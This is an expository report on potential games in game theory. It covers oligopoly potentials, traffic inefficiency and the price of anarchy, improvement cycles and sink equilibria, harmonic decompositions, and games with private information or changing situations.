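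Yildiz also presents a theorem that extends the investment example to games with many agents and strategies. It applies when each agent wants to choose more if the others do, and extreme enough values of θ make one choice best regardless of what the others do. If each agent's payoff is also single-peaked in its own choice, then as the errors shrink, the only behaviour left at almost every θ maximises the potential, whatever the distribution of the errors. At θ = 0.4, for example, both agents in the investment game stay out and get nothing, although investing together would give each 0.4.

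## Is the state the society settles in good for its members?

The two investors who stay out at θ = 0.4 are at the highest peak of their potential but not in their best state. Whether a society's peak is good for its members depends on what the potential measures. Monderer and Shapley left open what it measures for competing firms.

### What rival firms maximise

A monopolist maximises its own profit, while a competitive industry, in which no firm can influence the price, behaves as though someone were maximising social welfare. *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?* (Slade, 1994) derives the conditions under which a few rival firms also act as if one agent were maximising a "fictitious" objective function.

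Take two firms that make the same good at no cost and choose how much to produce. If firm 1 makes q₁ and firm 2 makes q₂, the good sells at a price of 12 − Q, where Q = q₁ + q₂ is total output. Firm 1's profit is then q₁(12 − Q). This is a small case of the model that Cournot published in 1838, and it has the exact potential

P = 12(q₁ + q₂) − q₁² − q₂² − q₁q₂.

The derivative of P with respect to q₁ is 12 − 2q₁ − q₂, which is also the derivative of firm 1's profit. The same holds for firm 2. Both derivatives are zero only at (4, 4), which is the equilibrium and the highest point of P.

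The table compares P with the firms' joint profit and with total surplus, which is that profit plus the buyers' gain. The buyers' gain, here Q²/2, is the most they would have paid minus what they do pay.

| Outputs | Potential | Joint profit | Buyers' gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 45 | 36 | 18 | 54 |
| (4, 4) | 48 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| (6, 6) | 36 | 0 | 72 | 72 |

Joint profit is highest when the firms make 6 units in total, and total surplus is highest when they make 12 and the good is free. The equilibrium maximises neither. Of the three states in the table, the firms prefer (3, 3), where each earns 18 instead of the 16 it earns at equilibrium, and the buyers prefer (6, 6).

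In every row, the potential is the average of joint profit and total surplus. With n identical firms producing equal amounts, it is

P = (1/n) × joint profit + (1 − 1/n) × total surplus.

With one firm, the formula gives profit. As the number of firms grows, it approaches total surplus, so it connects Slade's two familiar cases. Eleven firms would produce 11 units in total, for a surplus of 71.5 out of a possible 72.

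Bergstrom and Varian, in *Two Remarks on Cournot Equilibria*, devote one of the remarks to what a Cournot equilibrium maximises. For identical firms with a constant unit cost c, the weights above work even if the demand curve is not a straight line. Let p be the price and p′ the rate at which it changes with total output. The weighted sum stops rising when

(1/n)(p + p′Q − c) + (1 − 1/n)(p − c) = 0,

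which simplifies to p + p′Q/n = c. A firm making Q/n units satisfies exactly this condition when it can no longer gain by changing its output.

The duopoly's potential can also be written as total surplus minus (q₁² + q₂²)/2, which holds even when the firms' outputs are unequal. The subtracted term reflects the firms' power over the price. In *Solving oligopolistic equilibrium problems with convex optimization*, Egging-Bratseth, Baltensperger and Tomasgard (2020) similarly add terms for market power to social welfare, which turns most partial-equilibrium models of imperfect competition in energy economics into single optimisation problems.

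Slade also shows that equilibria which do not maximise the fictitious objective are generically unstable. To see why, suppose two agents choose numbers x and y, with u₁ = 3xy − x² and u₂ = 3xy − y². Their potential is 3xy − x² − y², and (0, 0) is an equilibrium, but the potential is higher at (1, 1). If the second agent moves to 0.1, the first agent's best reply is 0.15, the second then replies with 0.225, and the two keep moving away from zero. But in the duopoly, each reply is half the size of the deviation that caused it, so the firms return to (4, 4).

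### When the potential rises and the members lose

The potential may also be a poor guide to whether a change helps. *Cournot Competition* (2019) gives an example in which the price is 20 − Q and the firms have unit costs of 13 and 8. Cutting the first firm's cost to 12.5 raises its output from 0.67 to 1 and lowers the more efficient firm's from 5.67 to 5.5. Total surplus falls from 52.61 to 52.38 because the shift towards costlier production outweighs the benefit of slightly more output. Yet the potential's highest value rises from 36.33 to 36.75, if we set the potential to zero when neither firm produces.

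Traffic provides a starker case. Start with an example from the economist A. C. Pigou, in which a large number of drivers travel between the same two places. A wide road always takes 1 hour. A narrow road takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. As long as anyone is on the wide road, the narrow one is faster, so at equilibrium everyone takes the narrow road and spends an hour on it. If half of them took each road, the average would be

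½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾ of an hour.

Nobody would be worse off than at equilibrium, and half the drivers would save 30 minutes.

Two functions of x describe this society:

- The average travel time is x² + (1 − x), which is lowest at x = ½.
- The function that selfish drivers minimise is x²/2 + (1 − x), which is lowest at x = 1.

The second function is Rosenthal's with an integral in place of the sum, since each driver is now negligibly small. Its derivative is x − 1, the narrow road's travel time minus the wide road's, so the function falls whenever drivers move to the faster road. It leaves out the delay that a driver joining the narrow road causes for everyone already on it.

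Two routes lead from home to work. Each has a narrow stretch, which takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it, and a wide stretch, which always takes 1 hour. The stretches come in opposite orders on the two routes. The drivers split evenly, and each trip takes 1.5 hours. Then the city builds an instantaneous link between the midpoints, so that drivers can use both narrow stretches and skip the wide ones. All of them do so, and the trip takes 2 hours. No driver can gain by switching back to a wide stretch alone, because each narrow stretch now takes an hour, the same as a wide one. This effect is known as Braess's paradox. Hoefer (2019), in *Prices of Anarchy and Stability*, presents it in reverse, showing that destroying a fast connection helps every driver.

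When the link opens, the minimum of the function that the drivers collectively minimise falls from 1.25 to 1. A new road can't raise this minimum, because the old traffic pattern remains possible. A single decision maker minimising this function would therefore welcome the link, even though every driver's trip takes half an hour longer.

### How large the loss can be

Hoefer defines two ratios that measure the loss. The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead. Pigou's example has only one equilibrium, so both ratios are 1 ÷ ¾ = 4/3.

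Roughgarden and Tardos proved in 2002 that 4/3 is also the worst case for any road network with many small drivers, if each road's travel time has the form ax + b, with a and b not negative. Let f be the traffic on a road at equilibrium and g its traffic in the best pattern. The bound then follows in three steps:

1. Freeze each road's travel time at its equilibrium value, af + b. Every driver is already on a quickest route at these times, so rerouting everyone into the best pattern would not lower the total.
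2. The frozen times overstate the best pattern's true cost by ag(f − g) on each road. Since g and f − g add up to f, their product is at most f²/4. The overstatement is therefore at most a quarter of the time that drivers spend on that road at equilibrium.
3. The equilibrium total is then at most the best total plus a quarter of the equilibrium total, which makes it at most 4/3 of the best.

The potential gives a weaker bound with less work. On each road, the function that drivers minimise contributes af²/2 + bf, which is at least half of the road's total travel time, af² + bf, and never more than all of it. Write C for total travel time and F for the function. Because the equilibrium minimises F,

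C(equilibrium) ≤ 2F(equilibrium) ≤ 2F(best) ≤ 2C(best).

For Pigou's roads, these four numbers are 1, 1, 1.25 and 1.5. Roughgarden's *Potential functions and the inefficiency of equilibria* surveys bounds derived from potentials in routing, resource allocation, and networks whose users share the cost of building them.

Neither bound holds if travel time can rise steeply as a road fills. If the narrow road takes x¹⁰ hours, everyone still uses it and spends an hour there, but the best possible average is only about 0.28 hours. With x¹⁰⁰, the best average falls to about 0.05 hours. The price of anarchy keeps growing with the exponent, so it has no upper limit across all such roads.

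A society with only a few agents can have several equilibria with very different costs. *Routing Games* (2007) warns that this case looks like the one with many small drivers but requires different techniques. Imagine three people and six machines, where a machine takes as many minutes as it has users. Each person needs one of two sets of machines:

| Person | Short set | Long set |
|---|---|---|
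| 1 | A1, B1 | A2, A3, B2 |
| 2 | A2, B2 | A3, A1, B3 |
| 3 | A3, B3 | A1, A2, B1 |

If everyone uses the short set, each machine has one user and each person takes 2 minutes. If everyone uses the long set, each person takes 5 minutes, because two of the machines each person uses have two users. This is also an equilibrium. If Person 1 switched to A1 and B1, they would be the third user of one and the second user of the other, and would still take 5 minutes.

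The ratio here is 5/2, and no congestion game with costs of the form ax + b has a higher one. Suppose a resource has k users at an equilibrium and m in the best state. An agent switching alone to its part in the best state would share each resource with at most k others, so its cost on each would be at most a(k + 1) + b. No such switch lowers the agent's cost, so the total cost at equilibrium is at most the sum of m[a(k + 1) + b] over all the resources. For whole numbers, m(k + 1) is never more than 5m²/3 + k²/3. The equilibrium total is therefore at most 5/3 of the best total plus 1/3 of itself, which means it is at most 5/2 of the best total.

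The potential helps separate the good equilibria from the bad ones. Rosenthal's function is 6 when the three people use their short sets and 12 when they use their long sets, so the highest peak of the potential is the good equilibrium. In general, Rosenthal's function is at least half the total cost when costs have the form ax + b, and it never exceeds the total cost if costs do not fall as users join. The chain of inequalities above then shows that the total cost at the highest peak is at most twice the lowest possible total, so the price of stability is also at most 2. A society with little enough noise spends most of its time at that peak.

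This reassurance depends on the potential staying close to the members' total payoff. In the effort experiments it does not. With 15 subjects, the potential was highest at the equilibrium that paid everyone least.

### Making the potential the common good

*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) describes preferences in a potential game as "aligned with the global objective" that the potential represents. For the duopoly, this objective is a mixture that neither the firms nor the buyers care about. But under some arrangements, the objective is the members' total payoff.

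In the simplest case, all agents have the same goal. If two colluding firms each aim to maximize the industry's profit, the potential equals that profit apart from a constant, as *A Gibbsian approach to potential game theory* notes. In the duopoly, they would produce 6 units in total. This serves the common good of the firms only, since the buyers' gain falls from 32 to 18.

Another remedy is to charge agents for the harm they do to others. On Pigou's narrow road, one more driver slightly slows the fraction x of drivers already there, so the right toll is worth x hours. Travel time plus toll is then 2x, and drivers take the narrow road until this equals the one hour the wide road takes. That happens at x = 1/2, which is the best split. The function the drivers minimise is now x² + (1 − x), which is the average travel time.

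Yet the drivers are no better off until the city returns the toll money to them. Those on the narrow road drive for half an hour and pay a toll worth another half hour, and those on the wide road still drive for an hour. The entire gain is in the toll revenue, which is worth a quarter of an hour per driver. If the city shares it equally, everyone is as well off as if they had driven for three quarters of an hour and paid no toll.

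The third arrangement works for any measure of the common good, W. Pay each agent its marginal contribution, the difference between W with the agent taking part and W without it:

uᵢ(s) = W(s) − W(s without i).

If agent i alone moves the society from s to t, the last term stays the same, because it depends only on what the others do. So

uᵢ(t) − uᵢ(s) = W(t) − W(s),

and W is an exact potential.

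If W is total surplus in the duopoly, firm 1's marginal contribution is its profit plus q₁²/2. Subsidies of q₁²/2 to firm 1 and q₂²/2 to firm 2 remove the difference between the potential and total surplus. The firms then produce 12 units in total and sell them at a price of zero. If each makes 6, someone has to fund subsidies of 36, which is half of the surplus.

None of these arrangements guarantees that the society reaches the best state, since even agents who share a payoff can get stuck at a local maximum that is worse than the best state. Someone must also choose W, and adding up money or minutes assumes that a gain to one member makes up for an equal loss to another.

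### Behaviour as evidence of welfare

Without such an arrangement, the potential is still useful for prediction. A tax of 3 on each unit in the original duopoly subtracts 3Q from P and moves its peak from (4, 4) to (3, 3), the outputs the firms will then choose. But both firms would earn more without the tax if they made 6 units in total instead of 8, so the peak of P doesn't show which output is best for the industry.

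The ranking that fits a society's behaviour is no evidence of what its members want, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In some markets, the imagined consumer who stands in for all the buyers prefers one outcome to another when every actual buyer would be better off with the other.

Societies that behave alike in the aggregate can also differ in how well their members do. If both firms in the duopoly have a unit cost of 3, each makes 3 units and the price is 6. If the unit costs are 1 and 5 instead, the firms make 5 units and 1 unit, so total output and the price stay the same. Production costs 10 instead of 18, so the firms together earn 8 more. According to *Cournot Competition*, Bergstrom and Varian proved more generally that if every firm stays in business and the average unit cost does not change, welfare rises exactly when the costs become more unequal.

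## What happens when the relation runs in circles?

The firms and drivers of the previous section had a function to climb, even when climbing it did them no good. In matching pennies there is nothing to climb. Start at (heads, heads), where the row agent wins, and let the loser turn a coin over at each step:

1. The column agent switches to tails, which leads to (heads, tails).
2. The row agent switches to tails, which leads to (tails, tails).
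3. The column agent switches back to heads, which leads to (tails, heads).
4. The row agent switches back to heads, which leads to (heads, heads).

Each of the four moves raises the mover's payoff from −1 to 1, so the gains around the circle add up to 8. As explained earlier, such a circle rules out exact, ordinal and generalized ordinal potentials. Here it also rules out a weak potential, because each state has only one improving move and no function can rise on all four moves.

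For the same reason, no strict and transitive preference agrees with all four moves, since it would rank every state above itself. Ignoring the fourth move would let us rank the states in the order the other three reach them, but nothing in the game justifies overruling the row agent at (tails, heads) instead of the column agent at (tails, tails). Calling all four states equally good treats the agents alike, but it overrules the loser in every state. A person with circular preferences might pay a little for each step and end up back at the start. Whether an outsider could exploit a society this way depends on whose consent each move needs.

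### Letting the agents randomise

Matching pennies has a mixed equilibrium, in which both agents show heads half the time, but this is an equilibrium among lotteries. Each play still produces one of the four original states, and the loser would rather have shown the other side. If one agent shows heads half the time, every mix earns the other 0 on average, so neither has a positive reason to stick to the equilibrium mix.

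Agents who start elsewhere may never get there. In the replicator dynamic, a standard model of gradual learning, agents shift probability towards strategies that currently earn more than their average. Let p and q be the row and column agents' probabilities of heads. Then

dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)(2q − 1) and dq/dt = −2q(1 − q)(2p − 1).

Whenever p(1 − p) grows, q(1 − q) shrinks at the same percentage rate, so their product never changes. The product is 1/16 at the equilibrium and smaller everywhere else, so play that starts anywhere else can't reach the equilibrium. If the row agent starts at 80% heads and the column agent at 50%, the product is 0.04, and both agents swing between 80% and 20% forever.

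Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) explain in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* that when play circles through four states like this, its average over time approaches the mixed equilibrium. That equilibrium therefore describes the society's average behavior in the long run, even though the society is never in it.

With longer cycles, even the averages can fail to settle. One example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 2, the loser gets 1, and both agents get nothing for a draw.

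| Costly draws | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Paper | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Scissors | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Its arrows are the same as those of a game Lloyd Shapley published in 1964 to show that learning need not lead to equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, both agents play each strategy a third of the time. But if each agent keeps choosing the best reply to the other's average past behaviour, the loser eventually switches to the strategy that beats the winner's. Then the new loser does the same, and play passes through all six states that are not draws.

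With these payoffs, each stay lasts as long as twice the previous stay plus the combined length of the two before that. Each stay is therefore about 2.5 times as long as the one before. The averages keep moving because the latest stay always makes up about 60% of the history. Biggar and Papadimitriou proved that such a cycle attracts nearby play whenever no arrow leads out of it, whatever the sizes of the gains.

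This society is better off circling than at the equilibrium. The two agents' total payoff is 3 in every state on the cycle, but averages only 2 at the equilibrium, where a third of the rounds are draws. Kleinberg and others showed that in a three-player game with a similar cycle, this advantage can be arbitrarily large.

A different adjustment rule might still lead to equilibrium, but no rule works for every game. According to *Swim till You Sink* (2024), there is a game in which no rule both brings play to the equilibria from every starting point and keeps it there. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) shows that such games are exceptional. For all other games it constructs a rule under which only the equilibria recur, but the construction takes exponential time unless a widely held belief in computer science is false.

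### Ranking whole cycles

Another repair keeps the original states but does not rank states on the same cycle against each other. Two states belong to the same class if chains of improvements lead both ways between them, and a state on no cycle forms its own class. One class ranks above another if a chain of improvements leads to it from the other. This ranking has no cycles, because a chain that left a class and returned would make every state along it part of that class. In a finite game, the ranking therefore has at least one top class.

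These top classes are the sink components described earlier. Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta introduced them as a solution concept in 2005 and called them "sink equilibria" (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025, *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*).

The game with costly draws has nine states and four classes:

- The six states with a winner form one class, since the cycle connects them all.
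- Each of the three draws is a class of its own. Either agent gains by leaving a draw, and nobody ever gains by moving into one.

The six-state class ranks above every draw, and the draws are not ranked against one another. If we assign 0 to the six states and −1 to each draw, the resulting function rises with every move between classes and stays constant within a class. Every finite game has such a function. So this society acts as though it had an objective until it leaves a draw, after which its moves no longer increase the function.

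The price is silence about everything inside a class. In matching pennies all four states form one class, and the ranking contains no information.

When agents randomise and adjust gradually, the states form a continuum, and the notion of an exact cycle is too narrow. A broader notion is chain recurrence. A state is chain recurrent if play that starts there can return to it with the help of arbitrarily small nudges. *α-Rank* (2019) gives two examples under the replicator dynamic. In matching pennies, all mixed states belong to a single recurrent class. The coordination game has five classes, one for each of the four pure states and one for the mixed equilibrium. Charles Conley proved that the states of any such system divide into recurrent states and a remainder where play moves as if it were climbing a function. This is the continuous counterpart of the construction with 0 and −1.

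Papadimitriou and Piliouras suggested that the sink equilibria, which one can find from the arrows alone, are good stand-ins for the places where learning ends up. This is partly true. *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (2022) proves that states connected both ways by chains always lie in the same recurrent class. Biggar and Shames also showed that every attractor, a minimal set that draws in all nearby play, contains at least one sink equilibrium, and they conjectured that it contains exactly one. The conjecture holds in zero-sum games, but Biggar and Papadimitriou disproved it in general with a two-player game that has two sink equilibria and only one attractor.

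The arrows don't show simultaneous switches. Suppose two agents at some state in a sink equilibrium would each gain by switching, and either switch alone leads to another state in the same sink equilibrium. Agents who learn gradually shift some probability to their new actions at the same time, so sometimes both will have switched. The resulting state may lie outside the sink equilibrium, even though no chain of arrows leads out of it.

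### Cycles with a way out

Some games have both cycles and an equilibrium that the agents can reach from anywhere. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) gives an example in which either agent may leave a game of matching pennies. An agent who leaves loses 0.5, and an agent left without an opponent loses 1.

| Pennies with an exit | Heads | Tails | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −1, −0.5 |
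| Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −1, −0.5 |
| Exit | −0.5, −1 | −0.5, −1 | −0.5, −0.5 |

The original circle remains, but the loser at any point can also improve from −1 to −0.5 by leaving, and the agent left behind can then do the same. The improvement relation ranks (exit, exit) above all eight other states. It also ranks each of those eight above itself. The game is weakly acyclic, meaning that from every state some chain of improvements ends at an equilibrium.

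Whether the society reaches (exit, exit) depends on which improvements the agents choose. If they start in one of the four original states and make only best replies, they never leave those states, because turning the coin over gains 2 and exiting gains only 0.5. If every available improvement is equally likely, they reach (exit, exit) after six moves on average. Each agent then loses 0.5, whereas by circling each would break even on average.

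A finite game is weakly acyclic exactly when it has a weak potential, in the sense defined earlier. Milchtaich shows that this is equivalent to having a priority rule without cycles. A priority rule forbids some improving moves but leaves at least one available at every state that is not an equilibrium.

In the game with an exit, one such rule is that agents may only leave. The number of agents who have left is then a weak potential, because it rises with every permitted move. It would fall if an agent who had left returned to beat the one who stayed, but the rule forbids this move even though it gains the returning agent 1.5.

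Sometimes a mild priority rule is enough to remove the cycles. In games where agents move in turn and see every earlier move, a strategy is a plan for every situation that might arise. Improvements can run in circles because an agent who improves one part of its plan may also change another part that currently makes no difference. Milchtaich shows that forbidding these needless changes removes all the cycles, so every finite game of this kind is weakly acyclic.

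Weak acyclicity is also common in large games. Abbadi and colleagues cite a result by Johnston and others that, among games with many players, comparatively few strategies each, and at least one equilibrium, the share that is weakly acyclic approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of players grows. Abbadi and colleagues add that in a weakly acyclic game without ties, the smallest attractors of the replicator dynamic and related dynamics are exactly the strict equilibria.

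Recognising a weakly acyclic game can be hard. Zhao and Chai (2024), in *A Sufficient Condition for Weakly Acyclic games with Applications*, note that the problem is PSPACE-complete for games with short descriptions. They give a sufficient condition that also covers infinite games: for every chain of improvements, some state is at least as high as every state in the chain and lies on none of the chain's cycles.

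### Splitting a game into two parts

So far, this report has treated a game as either having a potential or lacking one. *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, by Candogan, Menache, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, makes this a matter of degree by splitting every finite game into three parts. The first part has an exact potential. In the second, the incentives to switch actions only circulate. The third consists of bonuses that an agent's own choices cannot affect, like the one added to the prisoner's dilemma earlier.

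The first part consists of the changes in a function P, chosen to minimize the sum of squared differences between those changes and the agents' actual gains. The rest of each gain is the circulating part, which Candogan and his co-authors call "harmonic". At every state, the harmonic gains from all the possible moves sum to zero. In a game with two agents and two strategies each, the harmonic gain is therefore the same at every step around the four states and equals the average of the four actual gains.

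Suppose both agents in matching pennies receive a bonus of 4 when both show heads. Their payoffs at (heads, heads) become 5 and 3.

| Move | Actual gain | Harmonic part | Change in P |
|---|---|---|---|
| (heads, heads) to (heads, tails) | −2 | 2 | −4 |
| (heads, tails) to (tails, tails) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (tails, tails) to (tails, heads) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (tails, heads) to (heads, heads) | 6 | 2 | 4 |

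The actual gains still sum to 8, so the harmonic part is 2 per move. P is 4 at (heads, heads) and 0 elsewhere. The split recovers the original game and the shared bonus.

The circle nevertheless breaks, because the column agent no longer wants to leave (heads, heads). With any bonus above 2, that state is an equilibrium and chains lead to it from every other state. With a bonus below 2, the column agent still gains by leaving, so the circle remains. The harmonic part is 2 per move in both cases, so its size alone does not determine whether a society circles.

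A less obvious example is rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes. The loser pays the winner 3 when paper beats rock, 6 when rock beats scissors and 9 when scissors beats paper. The harmonic part is ordinary rock-paper-scissors with a stake of 6 for every pair. The potential part gives an agent 1 for choosing rock or scissors and −2 for choosing paper, whatever the other agent does. So a common function can describe part of the agents' incentives even when their interests are completely opposed.

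A game with no potential part almost never has an equilibrium in pure strategies. In any joint state, the gains from all the moves agents could make sum to zero. At a pure equilibrium none of those gains can be positive, so all of them must be zero, and every agent must be indifferent among all its strategies. However, the game always has a mixed equilibrium in which every agent plays each of its strategies with equal probability.

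When the harmonic part is small, the peaks of P are nearly equilibria. An agent who leaves a peak cannot raise P, so it can gain at most the harmonic part of that move. With a bonus of 1 in matching pennies, for instance, the column agent gains 1 by leaving the peak at (heads, heads), within the limit of 2. Candogan and his co-authors also found that several common ways of adjusting lead agents near an equilibrium when they revise one at a time in a game close to having a potential.

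### How close is a society to having one objective?

Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, condense the split into one number. They measure the size of each part by the square root of the sum of its squared gains, and define

potentialness = size of potential part ÷ (size of potential part + size of harmonic part).

It is 0 for matching pennies, 0.36 for Shapley's game, and 1 for the prisoner's dilemma. For matching pennies with a shared bonus, it is 0.26 at a bonus of 1, 0.41 at the threshold of 2, and 0.59 at a bonus of 4.

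Bichler and colleagues generated a million random games of each size they studied and ran a standard learning algorithm on samples that had a strict equilibrium. Learning rarely converged when potentialness was below 0.4 and mostly did when it was above 0.6. The same pattern appeared in familiar economic games. Potentialness was very low for all-pay auctions (where losing bidders also pay), and learning failed to converge. It was much higher for first-price and second-price auctions, where learning succeeded.

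They then blended the two parts of each auction in different proportions. Learning began to converge at the proportion where a strict equilibrium appeared, which differed between auctions. This suggests that potentialness predicts convergence largely because it predicts whether there is an equilibrium to converge to.

As random games grow, their average potentialness falls, but the probability that a pure equilibrium exists approaches about 63%. Johnston and others show that nearly all many-player games with a pure equilibrium are weakly acyclic. A large society can therefore be far from having a single objective and still be able to reach an equilibrium from any state.

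*Priority Coordination Games* (2026) describes a family of games that have a harmonic part but no cycles. Each agent picks one of K priority levels, and its payoff depends on how early it is served. Raising its own level never moves an agent back in the queue, so every improving move raises the agent's level. With N agents, improvements therefore stop after at most N(K − 1) moves. The harmonic part changes how much agents gain but never reverses the direction of an improvement. Because the log-linear rule depends on the sizes of the gains, the harmonic part still affects how often noisy agents visit each state.

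Even in a purely harmonic game, some learners converge to equilibrium instead of circling forever. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) explains that common learning rules conserve a quantity in these games, as the replicator dynamic conserves the product of probabilities in matching pennies. But *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) shows that when learners are "optimistic", meaning they act on a forecast that the next payoffs will resemble the latest ones, their distance from equilibrium shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round.

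Potentialness also depends on the units in which we measure each agent's utility. If we double the column agent's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, neither agent's preferences change, but the gains around the four states become 3, 2, −1 and −6. Their average is −0.5, so the game now has a harmonic part of size 1 and a potential part of size 7, and its potentialness drops from 1 to 0.875.

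## Must all the agents share one state?

Every ranking and function so far compares joint states, so each assumes that the agents share those states. This can mean three different things:

- Every agent's utility function covers the same set of joint states.
- All the agents are in the same joint state at any given moment.
- Every agent observes which joint state that is.

The improvement relation, the composite relation and the potentials require only that the agents share a set of states, which is easy to arrange. If one firm cares about the price of steel and another about the price of wheat, a state can list both prices, and each firm's utility function can depend only on the price that firm cares about.

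To say where a society settles, we also need the agents to be in the same state. Suppose the row agent in the coordination game believes both agents are at (A, A), while the column agent believes both are at (B, B). Each is content with its own choice, but the actual state is (A, B), which is not an equilibrium.

Agents rarely need to observe the whole state. A driver choosing a road needs to know the travel times but not who else is driving. Under the log-linear rule, an agent needs to know only the payoff it would get from each of its options.

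### When the description leaves something out

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, describes a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, DC, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. If we list only the two cities and leave out where the traveller came from, each city appears to be preferred to the other. No strict preference can include both rankings, although the traveller may never go in circles.

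Splitting each city into two states according to where the trip began removes the circle. One arrow then leads from "Boston, from DC" to "New York, from DC", and another from "New York, from Philadelphia" to "Boston, from Philadelphia". We can now define a function that increases along both arrows by setting it to 1 at the preferred city for each trip and 0 at the other. The starting point was a hidden state, a variable that affects choices but is missing from the description. No move leads from "New York, from DC" to "New York, from Philadelphia", so the improvement relation does not rank these two states.

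In a society, the hidden state can be another agent's choice. An observer who sees only the column agent in the coordination game finds that it sometimes switches from A to B and sometimes from B to A. This looks like a circle, but it disappears when the observer includes the row agent's choice. In matching pennies, the column agent also switches in both directions, but including the row agent's choice reveals a real circle of four states.

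We could remove even that circle by splitting the states further. If each state of matching pennies also includes the number of moves made so far, the society never returns to the same state, and the move count is a function that rises with every improvement. The same method works for any behaviour, so the claim that a society climbs some function is empty if we may add any variable to the state.

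A commenter on Wentworth's essay raised a similar worry, that theorems of this kind "prove too much". Wentworth replied that ruling out cycles is a severe restriction. He compared it to an electric field, where moving a charge between two points takes the same energy along every route, just as the movers' total gains are the same along every route in a game with an exact potential. Another commenter asked about an agent that notices it is going in circles and stops. Wentworth answered that the agent never truly cycles, because the state of its cycle detector has changed. Both replies are reasonable, but the second weakens the first, since a large enough memory can turn any cycle into a path that never repeats.

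The restriction again rules out some behaviour if we limit the hidden variable before looking at the behaviour. If matching pennies has a hidden variable with ten possible values, there are 40 full states. After 40 improving moves in a row, the society must have visited some full state twice, so no function of the full state can have risen at every step. It is better still to name a variable we can measure separately, such as the traveller's starting city or, in a market, the distribution of wealth among the traders.

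### When agents know different things

Agents with private information can still share a joint state if each one chooses a plan, which gives an action for everything the agent might learn. The joint state lists one plan per agent.

In the earlier duopoly, the price was 12 − Q. Suppose it is now either 9 − Q or 15 − Q, with equal probability, and only firm 1 learns which before choosing its output. Firm 1's plan is a pair of outputs, L when demand is low and H when demand is high. Firm 2's plan is a single output q. In equilibrium, L = 2.5, H = 5.5 and q = 4.

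For each level of demand, the firms' profits have an exact potential of the same form as before. Its average is

V = ½[9(L + q) − L² − q² − Lq] + ½[15(H + q) − H² − q² − Hq].

As in the earlier case of small doubts about payoffs, this average is an exact potential for the plans, and the plans that maximize it are the equilibrium. In *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures*, Ui (2008) credits van Heumen and others with introducing such games, called Bayesian potential games, in 1996.

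If both firms knew the demand, they could maximise the potential by producing 3 units each when demand is low and 5 units each when it is high. No list of plans can achieve this, because firm 2 must choose its output without knowing the demand. *Price of Stability in Games of Incomplete Information* (2015) makes the same point about picking the state with the lowest social cost for each set of facts. A single decision maker who maximises V must therefore let each agent's part of the choice depend only on what that agent knows.

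Marschak and Radner call such a decision maker a team, meaning a group whose members share a goal but control different actions and have different information. A Bayesian potential game has the same equilibria as a team whose members all receive the potential. Ui uses this to apply results about teams to agents with different goals. For example, suppose the potential is concave (it has no separate peaks) for every set of facts. Then, under some technical conditions, plans that no agent can improve by a small change maximise V.

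The averaging requires exact potentials, or weighted potentials in which each agent's weight stays the same whatever the facts are. All the agents must also use the same probabilities, or they would not be averaging the same function.

Even if the game in each state has an ordinal potential, the game with expected payoffs may not. For example, matching pennies has an ordinal potential if both agents get a bonus of 4 at (heads, heads), and also if both get a penalty of 4 there, because neither version has an improvement cycle or a tie. But if the two versions are equally likely and neither agent knows which it is playing, the bonus and penalty cancel. The expected payoffs are then those of ordinary matching pennies, which has no potential of any kind.

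Extra information can't lower the highest value of the potential V, because agents can always ignore it, but it can leave the agents worse off. Suppose that to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent must open one of two doors, each equally likely to be the right one. Opening the wrong door counts as cooperating and reduces the agent's payoff by 10. An agent who has to guess gains at most 3 if right and loses 10 if wrong, so both agents cooperate and each gets 6. If both learn which door is right, both defect and each gets 1, even though the highest value of V rises from 0 to 4.

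Private information brought agents closer to having a single objective in the auctions and other economic games that Bichler and colleagues tested. They gave each agent four actions and up to four equally likely types, where an agent's type is what it alone knows about itself. Potentialness rose with the number of types. In the all-pay auction, learning had failed to converge when agents had no private information, but with private information it converged to an equilibrium in plans.

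### When the situation changes

So far, we have assumed that the facts stay fixed while the agents act. But what agents do now often changes the conditions under which they will choose next. Researchers call these conditions the "state" of the game. We will call them the "situation" to distinguish them from joint states.

A changing situation can cause trouble even for a lone agent. For example, a herder might have two pastures, each of which yields 2 if it was empty last season and nothing if it was grazed. The herder moves to the fresh pasture every season, back and forth forever. Adding the starting city to the description removed the traveller's cycle, but adding the condition of the pastures does not remove this one, because the same conditions return every two seasons. However, the herder makes only half the steps in the cycle, and each of those raises the yield. The other steps are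 changes in the grass, which lower it.

Marden's state-based potential games, introduced in 2012, put a condition on both kinds of step. As *A Strategic Learning Algorithm for State-based Games* (2018) presents them, they require a function φ(a, x) of the agents' actions a and the situation x such that:

- in every situation, when one agent switches actions, φ changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff;
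- if the agents repeat their actions, φ(a, x′) ≥ φ(a, x) for every situation x′ that might come next.

The herder's yield meets the first condition but not the second, because it drops from 2 to 0 if the herder stays put. When both conditions hold, any actions and situation that maximise φ form a "recurrent state equilibrium". The agents can keep repeating those actions, and none of them can gain by switching in any of the situations that keep recurring as a result. According to *Game Theoretic Control of Multi-Agent Systems* (2016), agents who switch only to better actions, and sometimes keep their current action out of inertia, reach such equilibria with probability 1.

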